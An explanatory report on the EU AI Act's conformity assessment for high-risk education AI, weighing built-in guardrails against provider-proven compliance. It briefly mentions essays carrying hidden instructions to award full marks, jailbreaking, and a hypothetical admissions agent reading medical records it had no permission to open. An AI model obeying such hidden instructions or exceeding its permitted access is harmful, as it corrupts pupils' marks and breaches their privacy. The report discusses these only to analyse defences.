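# Can Built-in Safety Features Replace Conformity Assessment for High-Risk AI? The EU AI Act and Education

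## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems in education

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classes software that marks exams or decides admissions as high-risk. Before such software is sold or used, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Built-in safety features, such as content filters or a compulsory sign-off by a teacher, cannot replace this assessment. The Act requires some of these features, but the provider must still show that the whole system complies, and several of the requirements cannot be met by any built-in feature. In education, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to review the evidence before the product reaches schools.

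The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the law's four levels of risk, from highest to lowest, as nine banned practices, high-risk uses, limited-risk uses, and the large remainder with little or no risk. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, adjusted and postponed those duties, and came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is the handiest text of the current Act, with the amendment merged into the original articles.

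### Kinds of built-in safety feature

An architectural safety feature is a protection built into an AI system's design, though the Act does not use the term. For example, the designers of software that marks school-leaving essays can limit what it is able to do, letting it propose a mark but not access the database of final grades. They can filter the model's inputs to catch essays with hidden instructions to award full marks, and its outputs to catch insulting feedback before a pupil reads it. Filters like these, which block or change unwanted inputs or outputs while the system runs, are called guardrails. The designers can also add an approval step, so that no mark leaves the system until a teacher confirms it, and have the software log every essay, mark and override. Finally, they can plan a fallback for cases the software handles badly, such as sending an illegible script to a human examiner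 without a mark.

These features address harm in different ways. A hard limit rules out certain failures whatever the model produces. A filter has to recognise each bad case, so it makes failures rarer but cannot rule them out. An approval step depends on how carefully the teacher checks. Logging helps people work out afterwards what went wrong, but it does not prevent failures.

Some of these features appear in the Act's requirements. Article 12 requires automatic logging, Article 14 mentions a "stop" button, and Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans. These articles do not use the word "guardrail", but Article 15 does require, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which is close to describing an input filter. The fullest official list of guardrails is in recital 12 of the 2026 amendment and includes refusal training, output controls, runtime prompt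 guardrails, content filtering, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The European Parliament and Council wrote it for a new ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The list provides useful terms, but it does not set a standard for AI systems that mark exams.

### The four uses in education

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its point 3 covers education and vocational training at all levels. It has four entries:

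- Determining access or admission, or assigning people to institutions. A program that ranks applicants for a nursing degree falls here.
- Evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer what a student learns next. Exam scoring is the European Commission's own example; a maths tutor that grades each exercise and picks the next unit from the grade would also belong.
- Assessing the appropriate level of education for a person. A placement tool that recommends an academic or a vocational track for twelve-year-olds is a case of this.
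- Monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests, as remote proctoring software does when it flags a candidate who keeps looking away from the screen.

Every entry in point 3 depends on the system's intended purpose, not on how the software works inside. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A tool that drafts worksheets for teachers is not listed, and Article 6(3) exempts some listed tools that pose no significant risk of harm. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a conformity assessment cannot make lawful a proctoring product that claims to read anxiety or guilt in a candidate's face.

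### What the system has to satisfy

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements, and Article 8 adds that providers should meet them in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Run a risk management system that finds, evaluates and reduces foreseeable risks over the system's whole life |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and examine it for bias |
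| 11 | Write technical documentation, before sale, that demonstrates compliance |
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Make the output interpretable for the school or other user, and supply clear instructions |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it in use |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep to it |

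Built-in safety features can meet much of what Articles 12, 14 and 15 require, and Article 9 expects providers to reduce risk through design where technically feasible. These features do less to meet Articles 10, 11 and 13. A filter cannot make training data representative or give a school accuracy figures for pupils writing in their second language. An essay marker could block every insulting comment, log every mark and require a teacher's approval for each one, and still grade those pupils half a band too low.

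### Who carries the duty

When a school buys an AI system that marks essays from a company, the company is the provider and the school is the deployer. The Act defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Only the provider is responsible for conformity assessment.

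A school that deploys a high-risk system has lighter duties than the provider. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's performance, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell pupils or applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. A public school must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This is separate from conformity assessment and covers the school's own plans for the system, including which pupils it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how pupils can complain.

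A university that writes and runs its own program to rank applicants is both provider and deployer. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the university takes on all the provider duties even if it never sells the program. The same applies if the university hires a contractor to write the code but runs the program under its own name.

Schools can also become providers without writing any software. Article 25 shifts the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third case is the most likely to apply to schools. If a school takes a general-purpose chatbot that its developer never meant for grading and configures it to mark final exams, the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must normally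 help by handing over documentation, explaining known failure modes and giving technical access for testing. But that duty disappears if the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The school can then be responsible for proving that a model complies without ever having seen its test results.

### From requirements to monitoring

The order of events is easiest to follow with a company that wants to start selling its essay marker in 2028.

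The provider starts by applying the requirements in the table above and testing whether the product meets them. It then assembles the technical documentation. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's architecture, main design choices, data, oversight measures, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. Small and medium-sized firms may supply this information on a simplified form.

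The company also needs a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling, monitoring and incident reporting, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. This system describes how the company works, whereas the technical documentation describes one product. It has to be proportionate to the company's size.

The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself, which has three parts under Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the product meets the requirements. It also checks that the product's design and development process and the arrangements for monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation. Annex VI does not require a new test of the product at this stage, so any evidence that the insult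 filter or the approval step works must already be in the file. The assessment therefore depends on the quality of the earlier testing.

If the company is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, stating under its sole responsibility that the system meets the requirements. The declaration makes the company responsible for compliance. The company must keep the declaration and the documentation available to the authorities for ten years. It then applies the CE marking, which is also used on toys and kettles. For software delivered online, the marking is digital, and users can reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code.

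As the last step before sale, the provider registers the system in an EU database. The entry gives the system's purpose, a brief account of its inputs and operating logic, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration of conformity. Annex VIII does not require the entry to include technical documentation or test reports. A head teacher who looks up the system can therefore confirm that the provider has declared conformity, but cannot see the evidence for it. Public authorities that deploy a system must also register their use, and they may not use it if they find that the provider has not registered it.

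After selling a product, the provider must collect and review schools' experience with it, correct or withdraw the product if the provider has reason to think it no longer complies, and report serious incidents. Serious incidents include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as well as deaths and injuries, so the provider might have to report a marking system that discriminates unlawfully. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products already on sale, can demand the documentation and the logs. The 2026 amendment generally gives this role to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, when the same company built both the education product and the general-purpose model it runs on.

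A product needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes to safety features can qualify. For example, a vendor that removes the teacher-approval step because schools find it slow has probably made a substantial modification.

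### Internal control and notified bodies

The Annex VI procedure is internal control, in which the provider assesses its own compliance. The alternative, in Annex VII, is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated for this work. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then grants or refuses a certificate.

Article 43(2), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk education systems to use internal control, which involves no notified body. The same rule covers everything in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. Only systems under point 1, on biometrics, may involve a notified body, and even there a provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (European technical standards officially recognised under the Act). Face-matching at the start of an online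 exam does not by itself involve a notified body, because Annex III excludes from its remote-identification category any system whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

The 2026 amendment left education with a single assessment route. It introduced a list of codes that determine which types of AI system a notified body may assess, and the list covers regulated products and biometric systems but not education. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other Annex III areas by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until it does, a CE mark on an exam-marking system will reflect the company's own assessment of its product.

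### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties binds education providers yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Article 113 as amended postpones them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not explicitly cover the section on conformity assessment procedures, but those procedures cannot apply to education systems until the classification rules do.

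In the amendment's recitals, the European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards, late official guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up the necessary authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. They believed that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs. The guidance on classification, for example, was due from the Commission by 2 February 2026 under Article 6(5), but a draft came out on 19 May, with comments open until 23 June (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). For education, the late standards probably mattered more than any shortage of notified bodies. Providers of education systems never deal with a notified body, but without standards each would have had to devise its own criteria for compliance and then assess itself against them.

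Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on sale or in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Recital 39 of the amendment clarifies that this exemption covers a type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline exempts every later sale of the same version. A company that first sells its essay marker in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private schools for years without a conformity assessment, provided it leaves the design unchanged. Few software companies do that for long, and after a significant change all the Act's duties for high-risk systems would apply at once.

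Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. An education ministry is clearly a public authority, but the Act does not define the term. In countries where churches or private foundations run publicly funded schools, a vendor with an old product may well argue that the 2030 deadline does not apply.

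## The case for treating safe design as compliance

In 2025 and 2026, engineers published many proposals for building legal rules into AI systems, so that software applies the rules every time a system acts. Their work supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that a system with the right architectural safety features does not need a conformity assessment, because the features already guarantee what the assessment would check. The weak claim is that the provider must still carry out the assessment, but the features generate most of the evidence for it. The rhetoric often favours the strong claim, but nearly all the detailed proposals support only the weak one.

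### Why check every use

A provider that assesses its essay-marking system in March cannot examine the essays that pupils will submit in June, but a built-in control can act on all of them. *AI Trust OS* (2026), which presents a design for a business compliance platform, expresses this as "continuous posture over point-in-time audit". The platform collects evidence from running systems on a schedule and whenever certain events occur, then updates the documentation to match. As a result, the evidence is more recent when an auditor reads it.

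Paperwork can also be wrong from the start. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a similar platform, identifies a "last mile" problem in which organisations write policies but never turn them into verified controls, so compliance rests on documents. A vendor's file may state that a teacher confirms every mark. If the software withholds each mark until a teacher confirms it, and logs the confirmation, the vendor has much better evidence than the statement alone.

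Another reason is that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can take many steps before anyone looks at the result. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, concludes that after-the-fact compliance checks can no longer govern systems that act at machine speed. *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds that a correct-looking final output does not show that the agent had authority for each step. An admissions agent might produce a sensible ranking of applicants after opening medical records it had no permission to read, and a reviewer who saw only the ranking would miss the breach.

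The cost argument is that a supplier can build a control once and reuse it across products, and a school can then buy software that is already safe instead of paying someone to vet it. Some of the tools are cheap to run. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) presents govllm, which uses a second language model to score each response against criteria such as data privacy and human oversight, and shows the scores to the user. It runs on an organisation's own ordinary hardware, with no outside service to pay for. The fuller architectures are not cheap to run, as Goujon's own figures show.

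### How governance by design works

Goujon, chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, calls his approach "governance by design". It translates legal duties into signed policies that software checks before an AI agent can do anything. He wrote it for the IT systems of large organisations, but the essay marker from the previous section can illustrate the steps:

1. A policy engineer writes a rule in code, such as "no mark enters the grade database until a named teacher has confirmed it". Two other people approve and sign the rule, and a cryptographic key seals it in a store that the agents cannot alter.
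2. The AI agent proposes an act, such as recording 14 out of 20 for a pupil.
3. A separate policy engine compares the proposal with the signed rules. This engine is ordinary deterministic software, so it always gives the same verdict on the same input.
4. If the verdict is yes, another component issues a short-lived permission for that one act.
5. A checkpoint in front of the database verifies the permission before the mark goes in, and the system logs the act.

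Goujon allows half a second for the whole chain in most cases. The policy engine can approve a limited class of routine, lower-risk acts in advance. Loosening a rule takes two signatures, but one authorised person can tighten one at once, on the reasoning that an extra refusal creates no new security risk. People also keep an emergency stop that works independently of the chain.

This design is attractive because safety no longer depends on the language model following instructions. A model that has misread its task, or that a pupil has tricked, can still propose a false mark, but the mark has no effect without permission. Goujon describes this property as guaranteed by construction, provided that every path has a working checkpoint, the keys are intact, and the system performs the same act it verified. Whether agents can get around the checkpoints has yet to be measured.

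Two weaknesses matter for schools. The first is that the policy engine can rely on false information. If the essay marker reports that a teacher has confirmed the mark, the engine will always approve the mark, whether or not the report is true. Goujon proposes taking the facts that decide approval from other components, which here might be the teacher's login.

The second limitation, which is harder to fix, is that the guarantee covers only what a policy can express. A policy can require a teacher's confirmation before a mark is issued, but it cannot ensure that marks are as accurate for pupils writing in their second language. No software can tell from a single essay whether the marker is biased, so somebody has to compare results across many scripts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a related proposal, lists the same limitation,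 noting that it governs an agent's actions and not the model's behaviour.

Goujon matches three features of his model to articles of the AI Act: checking each action against policy to risk management (Article 9), explanatory logs to transparency (Article 13), and the emergency stop to human oversight (Article 14). He leaves data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, and accuracy and robustness to future work. He also states that the book has no value as a compliance standard, and none of its performance figures were measured.

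His cost estimates weaken the argument about small suppliers. For an organisation with 500 software components, he assumes annual costs of €270,000 for staff to write and audit policies, €150,000 for the platform and about €30,000 for running the models, excluding construction. In his central scenario, savings reach his target of 2.5 times the cost only above about 450 components. These figures are assumptions, but they fit a bank better than a six-person company with one essay-marking tool. A small firm could afford a filter and an approval step, but would struggle to pay for the whole architecture.

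### Other ways to turn law into software

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) expresses four parts of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as formal rules: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. A monitor intercepts every output from an AI agent and every call it makes to another program, and rejects those that break a rule. The researchers tested the monitor on four case studies, using dialogues written to provoke violations. Rules of this kind suit duties that depend on recorded facts, such as whether a pupil's parent has consented.

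The *Five-Plane* proposal reports the best test result for enforcement by construction. It tested thousands of randomly generated chains in which one agent passed authority to another. The permissions matched the predictions of the formal rules in every trial, and the software rejected every attempt to gain extra authority. However, the full design requires the underlying agent software to allow intervention at seven points, so a vendor that builds on another company's agent gets only as much protection as that company's software permits.

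In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a scenario, cite the relevant legal provisions and decide whether the conduct was prohibited or permitted. They used another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to write 1,684 scenarios based on the AI Act and 1,012 based on the GDPR, and trained their model on half of each set. On the other half, they report average accuracy gains of 10.45% for the AI Act and 11.85% for the GDPR. Three doctoral students rated a sample of the scenarios above 95% on average for fit with the law, coherence and relevance.

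That is a useful improvement in a filter, but it is weak evidence of conformity. DeepSeek generated the scenarios and their correct answers, so the scores partly reflect agreement with its interpretation of the law. The two possible verdicts also fit poorly with an AI system that marks exams, which the Act permits under certain conditions. Most of those conditions concern the provider's data, testing and procedures, which are not visible in a single exchange with a pupil.

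### Who holds the strong claim and who holds the weak one

None of these papers argues outright that a provider with the right architecture may skip the conformity assessment. *AI Trust OS* comes closest, since it would replace companies' declarations about their systems with data from the systems themselves, but this evidence would still go to an auditor.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a case for treating safe design as compliance with one article of the EU AI Act, Article 9, which requires risk management throughout a system's lifecycle. In its design, a policy engine tracks a value, *v<sub>T</sub>*, as an agent works and continually compares it with a budget, *B*, that the organisation has set. The paper calls this "a runtime instantiation of lifecycle risk management". If that is right, running the engine is part of complying with Article 9, not just evidence of compliance.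 But somebody still has to identify the risks and justify the budget, and a badly chosen budget would let the engine approve harmful acts.

Goujon's phrasing suggests the strong claim, but his caveats support only the weak one. In one illustration, a compliance officer has eight weeks to produce an AI Act file and matches each requirement to a mechanism in the architecture. Goujon writes that the assessment "proceeds from the architecture rather than on a case-by-case basis", but he adds that the article-by-article analysis remains to be done.

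*Governance-as-Code* (2026) defends the weak claim most clearly. It argues that existing documentation, such as the fact sheets that developers publish with their models, does not detect when a system stops behaving as described. It adds that existing run-time controls do not produce evidence sorted by the articles of the Act, which a conformity assessment needs. The paper therefore turns the Act's requirements into checks that software can run and sorts the results by article. It includes a proxy for bias, adapted from research that gives a model pairs of prompts differing in one personal detail and compares the answers. For an essay-marking system, that could mean submitting the same essay under different names.

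*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, also makes the weak claim. It describes its design as aligned with regulatory expectations "by construction", but accepts that compliance also depends on the quality of the policies, validation in use and the organisation's own processes. An error in the paper shows why design alone is not enough. It places autonomous physical systems under the first category of Annex III, which covers biometrics, and a system built on that mistake would enforce it reliably.

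Other papers reject the strong claim. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) presents a control layer that treats an AI planner as an untrusted source of proposals, much as Goujon does, but it does not treat the AI Act as evidence that an automated governor can determine legal compliance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act regulates AI systems, not architectural patterns. An agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, so the paper advises providers to begin with an inventory of these. It also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This gives the weak claim some support, because run-time logging is an obvious way to make drift traceable.

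### A ban that depends on safeguards

The best legal precedent for the strong claim is the AI Act's ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which the European Parliament and Council added to Article 5 in a 2026 amendment. Many general-purpose image generators could produce both, so a ban on every system capable of producing them would have removed these generators from the market. Article 5(1a) therefore bans the sale of a system in only two situations.

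In the first, the system is intended to generate the material. A company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs cannot make it compliant by adding a filter. Recital 12 (part of the amendment's explanatory preamble) says that systems intended to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

The second situation concerns systems with other purposes, and the ban applies only if all of the following are true:

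- **The outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.** The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions have to make it so. A single freak output would probably not be enough.
- **It does not require significant technical modification.** If a user can get the material only by substantially re-engineering the system, the provider has not broken the ban.
- **Adequate safeguards are missing.** The provider escapes the ban if the system has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These have to reliably prevent the material, allowing for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

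Two companies could therefore sell the same image model, one lawfully and the other in breach of the ban, and the only difference would be their safeguards. The ban does not require either company to complete a conformity assessment or sign a declaration before sale. In this respect, the ban comes very close to treating safe design as compliance.

But the safeguards still have to work, and the provider needs a way to show that they do. Under recital 12, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each specific case. The provider also has to consider foreseeable ways around the measures. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted and are not binding by themselves, but the article itself uses the word "reliably", which would be hard to satisfy without test results. Recital 13 protects the legitimate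 use of a system in red-teaming to find out whether it complies with the ban on child abuse material. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

The duty also continues after release. When people get around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released. A company that runs its model through a website can monitor and report misuse, whereas the publisher of an open-source model has less control over downloaded copies. Schools and other deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material, so an art department that uses a poorly protected image generator for posters does not break it.

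The precedent is a poor fit for exam marking, though. The ban concerns a kind of output that a filter can at least try to recognise, but a filter can't detect a wrong mark because it looks just like a right one. The European Parliament and Council also chose not to extend the approach. In the same regulation, they kept the documentation duty in Article 11 and cut costs for smaller firms by other means, such as giving more of them access to a simplified quality management system previously limited to the smallest companies. Providers must still be rigorous enough to ensure compliance.

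The AI Act allows a substitute in one area, cybersecurity. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Recital 19 links this to a declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act. The provider can reuse proof it has already given, but a firewall or an input filter alone does not qualify.

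### England's list of features for classroom AI

England has tried something closer to judging compliance by a list of features. The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out the features and capabilities that AI products should have to be considered safe for schools and colleges. The department published these product safety standards on 22 January 2025 and last updated them on 19 January 2026. Before the update, it held discussions in schools with more than 1,000 pupils, according to slides titled *Generative AI in Education* (2026). The standards have no effect under the AI Act, but they show roughly what a regime based on features looks like.

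Many of the demands are very specific:

| Area | Examples of what the department expects |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and common misspellings |
| Monitoring | Log prompts and responses, and alert staff to possible safeguarding problems |
| Security | Resist jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules) and test new versions before release |
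| Cognitive development | Start with hints, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt by the pupil |
| Emotional and social development | Avoid phrases such as "I think", and enforce time limits that pupils cannot bypass |
| Mental health | Detect signs of distress, such as sudden night-time use, and direct the pupil to human help |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, pressure through guilt or fear, and wording that steers users towards paid options |

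Other sections cover a product's stated purpose, privacy, intellectual property, design and testing, and governance. A supplier can build most of what the table lists, and a school could test much of it in an afternoon.

The list is weakest on the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The Department for Education includes automated marking among its eight categories of use, but its sections on filtering, monitoring, cognitive development, emotional development and mental health are aimed mainly at tutors, chatbots and other tools that pupils use directly. For the quality of marking, the list sets only general expectations that suppliers will test the product with a diverse and realistic range of users and that the product will consistently perform as intended. It sets no accuracy threshold and includes no feature that would serve the same purpose.

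The standards are guidance with limited legal force, and most of the requirements begin with "we expect". Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026) records firmer language from Olivia Bailey, an education minister, who told Parliament on 27 January 2026 that the standards set out safeguards developers "must meet". Some features may help a supplier comply with separate, binding laws on data protection, equality or online safety. But the guidance itself sets no penalty for an AI tutor that gives away the answer too soon.

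Suppliers are also responsible for checking their own products and should provide evidence that they meet the standards. Teachmate (2026), whose platform serves more than 2,300 schools, published a table explaining how it meets each one. Urquhart made a stronger claim for Oak National Academy's lesson-planning tools in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet the new sections. Part of the difficulty may be knowing what counts as meeting them. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to submit imagined scenarios that illustrate the standards, for an online resource the university is developing with the Department for Education.

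Ministers have since decided not to rely on suppliers' assurances alone. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported the first plans for the scheme on 8 October 2026, when it was unclear whether companies would have to take part. In early November, the education minister Paul Waugh said that schools wanted to be certain the products they buy are safe (*Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister*, Tes, 2026). A week later, the Department for Education opened a consultation on a scheme covering AI tutors, platforms for special educational needs and school management systems (*DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, Tes, 2026).

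Lucas (2026) explained in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the department would run the scheme itself and certify products that meet safety requirements. The proposal followed a report in which the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found recurring compliance gaps. The government is proposing these checks less than two years after publishing its list of features, and it may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer.

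## The case that design features must be proved by the provider

The EU AI Act requires a provider to make a safe product and, under Article 16, to demonstrate compliance to any national authority that makes a reasoned request. Article 11 makes evidence of compliance a requirement too, so a company with faultless software would be in breach if it had no such evidence.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that EU product laws generally state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical solution to the manufacturer. A guardrail is one such solution, so installing it does not prove that the product achieves the required result.

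There is also a practical argument, not spelled out in the Act, that the provider can produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else because it has the training data, the abandoned versions and the test results. A buyer can see that a product has a filter but not how often the filter fails. In a sales demonstration, a filter that catches 60% of bad outputs looks much like one that catches 99%. A mistake can also harm the pupil. According to Recital 56, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* sets beside the original articles, AI systems in education may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

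### An essay marker for a bilingual region

Suppose that a regional education authority buys software to mark the history essays that pupils write at the end of compulsory schooling. Pupils can write in the country's majority language or in a regional minority language. The vendor advertises three built-in features:

- A topic filter sets aside any essay that does not address the exam question.
- A confidence threshold decides which essays need a human. The model rates its confidence in each mark from 0 to 1, and the software sends every essay rated below 0.8 to an examiner.
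- Automatic logs record every essay, mark, confidence score and correction.

The vendor is the provider and the authority is the deployer. All three features are sensible, and a short demonstration would confirm that they exist, but the vendor still has much to prove.

### Article 9 step by step

Under Article 9, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the vendor must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the product as intended. The software might mark minority-language essays too harshly, penalise a sound but unusual argument, or treat a dyslexic pupil's spelling as a sign that the pupil is weak at history. The topic filter helps with none of these risks and adds another, because it could set aside a good essay that approaches the question from an unexpected angle. The vendor must also consider whether the system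 is likely to harm people under 18, who in this case write nearly all the essays.

Next, the vendor must estimate how likely and how serious each risk is, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. For example, an authority short of examiners might lower the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 so that fewer essays need human review, or a school might try the software on geography essays. Once the product is on sale, the vendor must also evaluate any risks that emerge from its monitoring data.

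Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The provider's risk management therefore does not cover the region's decision to let a single exam determine which school a pupil attends.

The provider then adopts measures against the risks it has found and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 gives no formula for this judgment and does not specify who makes it, but under internal control it can only be the provider. Someone at the company has to decide, for example, whether one badly wrong mark in 200 is tolerable, because a filter or log cannot make that decision.

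Alongside these steps, the vendor must test the system to choose the best measures and to confirm that it performs consistently and meets the requirements. The vendor can test at any point in development, including in real-world conditions, but must test before sale. It must also define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. For the essay marker, a suitable threshold might be that at least 95% of marks fall within two points of the mark that experienced examiners agree on, in each language separately. Setting the threshold in advance prevents a vendor that scores 91% from then lowering the threshold to 90%.

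This kind of threshold is easy to confuse with the product's confidence threshold. The 95% figure is a pass mark for the product, while the 0.8 setting determines which essays go to a human. A vendor can have the setting without defining a pass mark.

### Why design comes before filters and warnings

Article 9(5) sets out three kinds of measure:

1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
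2. Where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

The vendor of the essay marker could first train the model on many more minority-language essays, or leave that language out of the product. If some risk remained, the vendor could send doubtful essays to an examiner. Finally, it would tell the authority how accurate the software is in each language and train examiners to spot its typical mistakes.

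This order probably comes from product safety engineering, though the Act does not explain its origin. A machine builder first tries to design out any gap that could crush a hand, then fits a guard over any gap that has to stay, and only then puts a warning in the manual. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to follow the same three stages in that order. Recital 46 of the AI Act, in Hannes Snellman's text, refers to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common approach to product rules, and mentions the Machinery Directive among the laws that may apply to a single product. The reasoning carries over easily to software, because a hazard that the designer has removed cannot hurt anyone, whereas a guard can break and a warning can go unread.

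The comparison with machinery suggests that guardrails such as filters and confidence thresholds are not safe design, the most favoured kind of measure, though a vendor would probably describe them that way. They leave the fault in the model and are meant to catch its consequences, much as a guard on a machine leaves the moving blade in place. On that reading, a vendor that relies on the confidence threshold should first explain why it could not correct the fault itself, perhaps because too few minority-language essays exist to train on.

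The provision on mitigation and control supports this inference. It applies only to risks that the provider cannot eliminate, which would make little sense if a vendor could add a filter without first trying to eliminate the risk. A vendor could still dispute the inference, because Article 9(5) does not say "in this order" and the software around a model is also part of the system's design.

### What a guardrail can put in the file

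The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date. Annex IV sets out its contents under nine headings. For the essay marker, the vendor can describe the filter and confidence threshold as part of the system's architecture, list the threshold among the oversight measures, and use logs from trial runs to support its test results.

Other items need people to write down what they decided and why. Annex IV requires the rationale for key design choices, the assumptions behind them and any trade-offs. Anyone with access to the code can see that the confidence threshold is 0.8, but not why the vendor chose 0.8 over 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 would send more essays to examiners, which would cost the authority more but reduce the number of wrong marks. The documentation should explain this trade-off.

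The vendor must also supply signed and dated test reports, the system's known limits, and the unintended outcomes it can foresee. It must explain why its performance metrics suit the product and include a plan for monitoring the product after sale. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for that plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for education systems begin.

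The table applies the same analysis to the main duties of the vendor and the authority.

| Requirement | What the three features contribute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | A way to catch off-topic essays and doubtful marks | The list of risks, pass marks fixed before testing, and a reasoned judgement on the remaining risk |
| Article 10, data | Nothing | The origin and make-up of the training essays in both languages, and a check for bias |
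| Article 11 and Annex IV, documentation | Material for the system description | Reasons for design choices, signed test reports, known limits and the monitoring plan |
| Article 12, logging | The logs | A check that they record the events that matter |
| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | Human marking for some doubtful essays | Error rates by language, and results from attempts to fool the model |
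| Article 17, quality management | Data for staff who monitor the product | Written procedures, a testing schedule and named responsible managers |
| Article 26, the authority's use | Warning signs of a problem | Competent examiners with enough time, and someone to act on the warnings |
| Article 27, impact on rights | Facts about the product | The authority's own account of the pupils affected, the possible harms and its response |

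Even logging, where the feature and the requirement match most closely, does not automatically meet the requirement. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. If the essay marker's logs do not record the language of each essay, nobody can use them to discover that it marks essays in one language badly.

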